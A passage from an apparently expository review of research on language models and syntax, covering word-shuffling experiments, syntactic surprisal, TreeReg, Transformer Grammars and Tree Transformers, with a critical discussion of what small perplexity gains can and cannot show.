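| Keep only nouns | 20% | None |

Shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% of the information in the farther range. In their abstract, O'Connor and Andreas give the loss from this shuffling and from keeping only nouns as "less than 15%", which is lower than several of their detailed results. Keeping only nouns slightly improved the predictions in the farther range. Deleting words can't add information, so they suggest that the deletion kept the model from overfitting.

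These are all percentages of a small improvement. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, or about 0.06 bits per token. Losing 55% of that improvement would worsen prediction by about 0.03 bits per token.

These percentages also don't measure how much a model relies on syntax. In "The keys to the cabinet were", the word that determines "were" is only four words back, so shuffling text from hundreds of tokens earlier doesn't move it. A model could parse every sentence perfectly, rely on the parse for every verb, and still show no loss in this experiment. O'Connor and Andreas state that their experiments do not cover syntax within the sentence.

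Distant text is more useful for things like repeated names. An induction head can predict the second "Kowalski" by copying only if the first "Anna" and "Kowalski" are next to each other. Shuffling all the words nearly always separates them, while shuffling three-word pieces often keeps them together. This may partly explain why keeping the pieces intact reduced the damage from 84% to 50%.

### Training on shuffled sentences

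In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order. They then trained it further on normal text for standard tests of language understanding, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

The model trained on shuffled text scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one trained on normal text throughout. One of the tests, PAWS, uses pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of word order. Even there, the model trained on shuffled text got 89.7% right, compared with 94.5% for the other model. Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's success on such tasks comes largely from learning which words tend to occur together.

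These tests measure accuracy rather than prediction loss, though, and the model could have learned word order during the further training. When the researchers shuffled the text for that stage too, accuracy dropped noticeably on all but two of the tasks. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2022 that the models trained on shuffled text had also kept some information about the original order, partly because shuffling whole words left the pieces of each word in sequence.

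Tests of grammar gave a very different result. Sinha and colleagues hid a verb and checked whether the model, without further training, preferred the form that agrees with the subject. Accuracy fell from 91% to 59% on Wikipedia sentences with another noun between subject and verb, and from 88% to 71% on a set of constructed sentences. Guessing would score 50%. On a third set, in which random words replaced the originals, both models scored about 68%.

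Shuffling destroys familiar word sequences along with trees, so the drop from 91% to 59% could be due to either. To help separate the two, the researchers made another version of the model in which they kept runs of four words intact and shuffled the runs. It trailed the normal model by only 1.3 points on the language understanding tasks, but its accuracy on the Wikipedia verbs was 67%. Keeping short sequences intact therefore recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The rest depends on something that spans more words, which could be a tree or just the order of words farther apart.

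Sinha and colleagues also trained a small neural parser on the models' hidden states. It found 87% of the links between words in newspaper sentences when it used the normal model, and 79% when it used the model trained on shuffled sentences. It found 80% with a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency. That model had no sentences to learn from, so most of the parser's success must come from its own training.

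Using a structural probe, Vigneaux and colleagues recovered only 9.3% of the links from Sinha and colleagues' fully shuffled model. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the hardest relations to recover from this model, although they are among the easiest to recover from BERT. Distance no longer mattered (its coefficient in their equation shrank to −0.002), and the full equation explained only 20% of the variation between relations. The patterns in normal models are therefore not just a product of the treebank or the scoring.

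BERT and the shuffled RoBERTa differ in more than word order, which weakens the comparison. The score of 9.3% is also strangely low, about what random trees would get. A probe should do better than that even on a model that represents only word classes, since it could learn, for example, that "the" usually belongs to a noun. Running the same code on the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on normal text would rule out a technical fault. The shuffled model dates from 2021 and has 125 million parameters, so these results don't show how much a current model depends on word order.

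### Splitting a word's surprisal

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and divides up the loss, which for a single word is also called surprisal. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) separated the part due to syntax by having models predict a word's grammatical role as well as the word.

They described roles with supertags, which are detailed word classes that record what a word combines with. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree", where it has no object, and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns". If every word had only one possible tag, the split would be exact:

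$$-\log_2 P(\text{word}) = -\log_2 P(\text{tag}) - \log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{tag})$$

The first term on the right would be the syntactic surprisal, and the second would be the surprisal of the word among all those with the same tag.

After "The squirrels gathered", however, a reader doesn't yet know which tag is right. Arehalli and colleagues therefore use the tag's probability both before and after the word appears:

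$$S_{\text{syn}} = -\log_2 \sum_{c} P_{\text{before}}(c)\, P_{\text{after}}(c)$$

The "before" probabilities come from going through every possible next word and adding up how likely each word is to have the tag $c$. Here is the calculation for "gathered", with invented numbers:

| Tag | Before | After | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb without an object | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Verb with an object | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

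The products add up to 1/4, so the syntactic surprisal is 2 bits. If the model gave "gathered" a probability of 1/1,024, its total surprisal would be 10 bits, and the other 8 bits would come from the word being this verb rather than another.

In the results, "microbes" after "the newfound" had high total surprisal but low syntactic surprisal, because a noun was likely there but this particular noun was not. "Trying" in "girls trying to save up" scored high on both, because it begins a relative clause that omits "who are". Syntactic surprisal did not correlate significantly with word rarity, so it seems to isolate something other than vocabulary.

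Dividing the average syntactic surprisal over a long text by the average loss does not give the share of the loss due to syntax, because syntactic surprisal can exceed total surprisal. Suppose the model is certain that "gathered" comes next, so the total surprisal is zero. Both tags still have a probability of 1/2 before and after the word, so the products add up to 1/2 and the syntactic surprisal is 1 bit.

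Even an exact split would divide only the loss that a model still has, whereas we want to know how much loss its knowledge of syntax has already removed. A model that always predicted the right tag would have no syntactic surprisal, so syntax would account for 0% of its remaining loss, however much the model relied on a parse to predict those tags.

Arehalli and colleagues had another purpose, which was to predict how much people slow down at sentences like "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation". Giving syntactic surprisal its own weight made the predicted slowdowns larger, but they were still about ten times too small. (The models were recurrent networks, not transformers.)

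### Rewarding a transformer for tree structure

TreeReg, a method from Nandi and colleagues, encourages a transformer to use trees by adding a term to the training loss that is low when certain hidden states reflect the correct parse. Like span contextual invariance, it treats a phrase as a part of the sentence that is independent of its surroundings.

Let $h_j$ be the output of a few chosen attention heads at word $j$, scaled to length one. The independence of a phrase that runs from word $i$ to word $j$ is

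$$\mathrm{SCIN}(i,j) = \lVert \mathrm{orth}(h_j, h_{i-1}) \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{orth}(h_{j+1}, h_j) \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{orth}(x,y) = x - (x \cdot y)\,y$$

The first term compares the end of the phrase with the word before the phrase, and the second compares it with the word after. Each is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Now suppose that the correct parse cuts this phrase in two after word $p$. TreeReg scores every possible cut $q$ by the independence of the two halves and penalises the model if the correct cut does not stand out:

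$$s(i,q,j) = \mathrm{SCIN}(i,q) + \mathrm{SCIN}(q+1,j)$$

$$\ell(i,j) = \log \sum_{q=i}^{j-1} e^{s(i,q,j)} - s(i,p,j)$$

"Ate red apples" can be split in two places. If the correct split, "ate | red apples", scores 3 and "ate red | apples" scores 2, the penalty is 0.31. If they score the same, it is 0.69. Training adds the sum of these penalties over all the phrases in the parse to the ordinary prediction loss. The model needs parses only during training, and afterwards it runs like any other transformer.

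In the main experiment, Nandi and colleagues applied this to two of the eight heads in one layer of a 16-layer model, at every tenth training step. They measured perplexity on text from the same source as the training data and on the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of newspaper articles:

| Training text | Same source, ordinary | Same source, TreeReg | Penn Treebank, ordinary | Penn Treebank, TreeReg |
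|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.6 | 22.3 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Wikipedia | 17.5 | 17.8 | 331.5 | 411.1 |
| Wikipedia and some news | 18.3 | 19.7 | 53.2 | 50.8 |
| News, starting from Sheared Llama 1.3B | 9.24 | 9.41 | 15.2 | 14.3 |

TreeReg made predictions slightly worse every time on text from the same source as the training data. (When the training data was Wikipedia and some news, the same-source figures are for Wikipedia.) On the Penn Treebank, it made predictions better in three cases and much worse in one. The largest improvement, a drop in perplexity from 49.1 to 44.6, is about 0.14 bits per token, or 2.5% of the loss.

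Nandi and colleagues trained their model on a collection of Wall Street Journal news, which is also the source of the Penn Treebank articles they present as unfamiliar text. Perplexity was still more than twice as high on the Penn Treebank, which suggests that the two collections differ in formatting or preparation. TreeReg may have made the model less sensitive to such differences, which would be useful but is not obviously a matter of syntax.

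The effect on grammar was much larger. With news as the training text, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.8% on BLiMP and from 71.9% to 80.0% on SyntaxGym, which compares the surprisal of words in related sentences. On a separate test of whether models form questions by the hierarchical rule, average accuracy rose from 42.1% to 99.6%.

Part of the BLiMP gain doesn't depend on correct trees. When Nandi and colleagues trained a model with random trees, it still scored 73.4%, achieving nearly half of the improvement. On SyntaxGym, random trees gave no benefit. Nandi and colleagues report only grammar scores for this control, so we can't tell whether random trees would also have lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank.

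They also tried to recover trees from the same heads at every layer. The trees were close to random at the first layer and matched the correct parses increasingly well up to layer 12, where TreeReg was applied and the F1 score reached 95. By layer 16 they were nearly random again. Even a model trained to build trees seems to use or discard them before it outputs a word.

### Designs with trees built in

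Transformer Grammars go further and predict the tree's brackets and phrase labels along with the words. When the model closes a phrase, it combines the parts into a single representation, and an attention mask then hides the words inside the phrase from later steps.

*Hierarchical syntactic structure in human-like language models* (Wolfman, Dunagan and colleagues, 2024) compared a tree-based model, called a Transformer Grammar, with a plain transformer. Both had 252 million parameters and were trained on the same 40 million words. The Transformer Grammar had a perplexity of 32.8, compared with 34.1 for the plain transformer, which is an improvement of about 0.05 bits per token, or 1% of the loss.

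Nandi and colleagues list a much worse perplexity for Transformer Grammars (30.3) than for their own plain model (21.6). But they took the 30.3 from an earlier study, and perplexities from different studies are hard to compare, because a model that cuts text into smaller tokens has an easier prediction to make each time. The matched comparison is more reliable. They also list a perplexity of 19.9 for Pushdown Layers, a different tree-based design, so trees don't always make perplexity worse.

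Aljaafari and colleagues found that merging each phrase into one vector ruined the answers of ordinary models. Yet in the matched comparison, a Transformer Grammar predicts words about as well as a plain transformer, even though it has to work with one representation per finished phrase. Ordinary models may therefore need separate word vectors only because they were trained with them. But a Transformer Grammar also learns from parsed sentences, which ordinary models do not.

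Two models with nearly the same loss can also work differently. Wolfman and colleagues used surprisals from the Transformer Grammar and the plain model to predict brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince*. The Transformer Grammar did better in a region on both sides of the brain that earlier research had linked to sentence structure, and the plain model did better in two other regions.

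Tree Transformers get no parses at all and have to find the phrases themselves. The model estimates a probability $a_k$ that words $k$ and $k+1$ belong to the same phrase, and it multiplies the attention between two words by all the probabilities that lie between them:

$$C_{ij} = \prod_{k=i}^{j-1} a_k$$

If a phrase boundary separates two words, one of these factors should be close to zero, so the words should barely interact. Because the probabilities can only grow from layer to layer, small phrases merge into larger ones.

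Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a BERT-sized model of this kind on 51 million tokens. The probabilities $a_k$ were close to 0.5 between all neighbouring words in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third, so they hardly showed where any phrase began or ended. With every $a_k$ at 0.5, the mask halves the attention for each extra word of distance, which favours nearby words but does not represent a tree. From the fourth layer up, the model was practically an ordinary transformer.

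The small remaining differences did produce trees, but odd ones. In simple sentences like "the dogs run", the model joined "the" to "dogs" first in 93% of cases. When the noun had an adjective, the model joined "the" to the adjective before adding the noun in 82% of cases, a grouping found in no standard theory of syntax. It kept only 5% of relative clauses together as a phrase. Ginn suspects that the model may just have been joining the first two words of the sentence.

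The trees also helped little with grammar. Ginn trained the model to spot agreement errors on examples where matching the verb to the nearest noun works as well as matching it to the subject, then tested it on sentences where only matching it to the subject works. The model's F1 score was 66.7, compared with 65.5 for ordinary BERT, and 57.4 compared with 54.6 on very deeply nested sentences. Ginn didn't compare the models' prediction loss. The result shows that giving a transformer a place to store trees doesn't make it learn them, at least with this mask and this amount of text, but it isn't evidence that correct trees would fail to help.

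### Why small gains are hard to interpret

Building trees into a transformer changes its loss by at most a few per cent in these experiments, and sometimes raises it. Either trees matter little to prediction, or an ordinary transformer already learns most of what they would add.

The gain from adding trees to a language model measures only the benefit the model hadn't already learned from text, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on trees. Suppose tree structure can lower the loss by 0.50 bits per token in total, and an ordinary model has already achieved 0.45 of that by learning from text. Adding trees would lower its loss by the remaining 0.05 bits. The gain would be the same if trees could lower the loss by only 0.05 bits in total and the model had learned nothing about them.

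Adding trees can also hurt prediction in ways that hide the benefit. TreeReg forces some of the heads to arrange their output in a particular way, when they might have been more useful doing something else. A Transformer Grammar has to predict every bracket as well as every word.

If ordinary models learn trees from text, extra help with tree structure should matter less for a model trained on more text. TreeReg raised SyntaxGym accuracy by 8.1 points in the model trained from scratch, but by only 1.6 in Sheared Llama, which had already been trained on far more text. This result fits that prediction, although Nandi and colleagues suggest instead that a large trained model is harder to change. But in the smaller experiment, TreeReg's advantage on SyntaxGym grew as the training text increased from 10% to 100% of the collection. The full collection has only about 40 million words, so the ordinary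 model may not have had enough text to catch up.

The same experiment suggests that at least the grammar the ordinary model had not learned would do little to improve its predictions. That model failed 28% of the SyntaxGym tests. With TreeReg, it learned a good deal of the missing grammar, but its predictions on text from the same source got slightly worse. Either the extra grammar rarely affects the next word in ordinary news text, or the constraint harmed prediction more than the grammar helped.

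These results don't show how much a trained model's predictions depend on the grammar it has learned. To find out, researchers would have to remove that grammar from the model and measure the loss on ordinary text. Kryvosheieva and colleagues disabled units that respond to grammar, but measured only accuracy on BLiMP. A more useful experiment would erase the directions that a structural probe reads, erase equally large random directions for comparison, and record the increase in loss for each kind of word. If the increase were small and mostly at verbs and function words, trees would explain little of the model's predictions. If loss also rose on names, idioms and facts, either the model uses its parse much more widely than the circuits found so far suggest, or the erased directions also carry other information.
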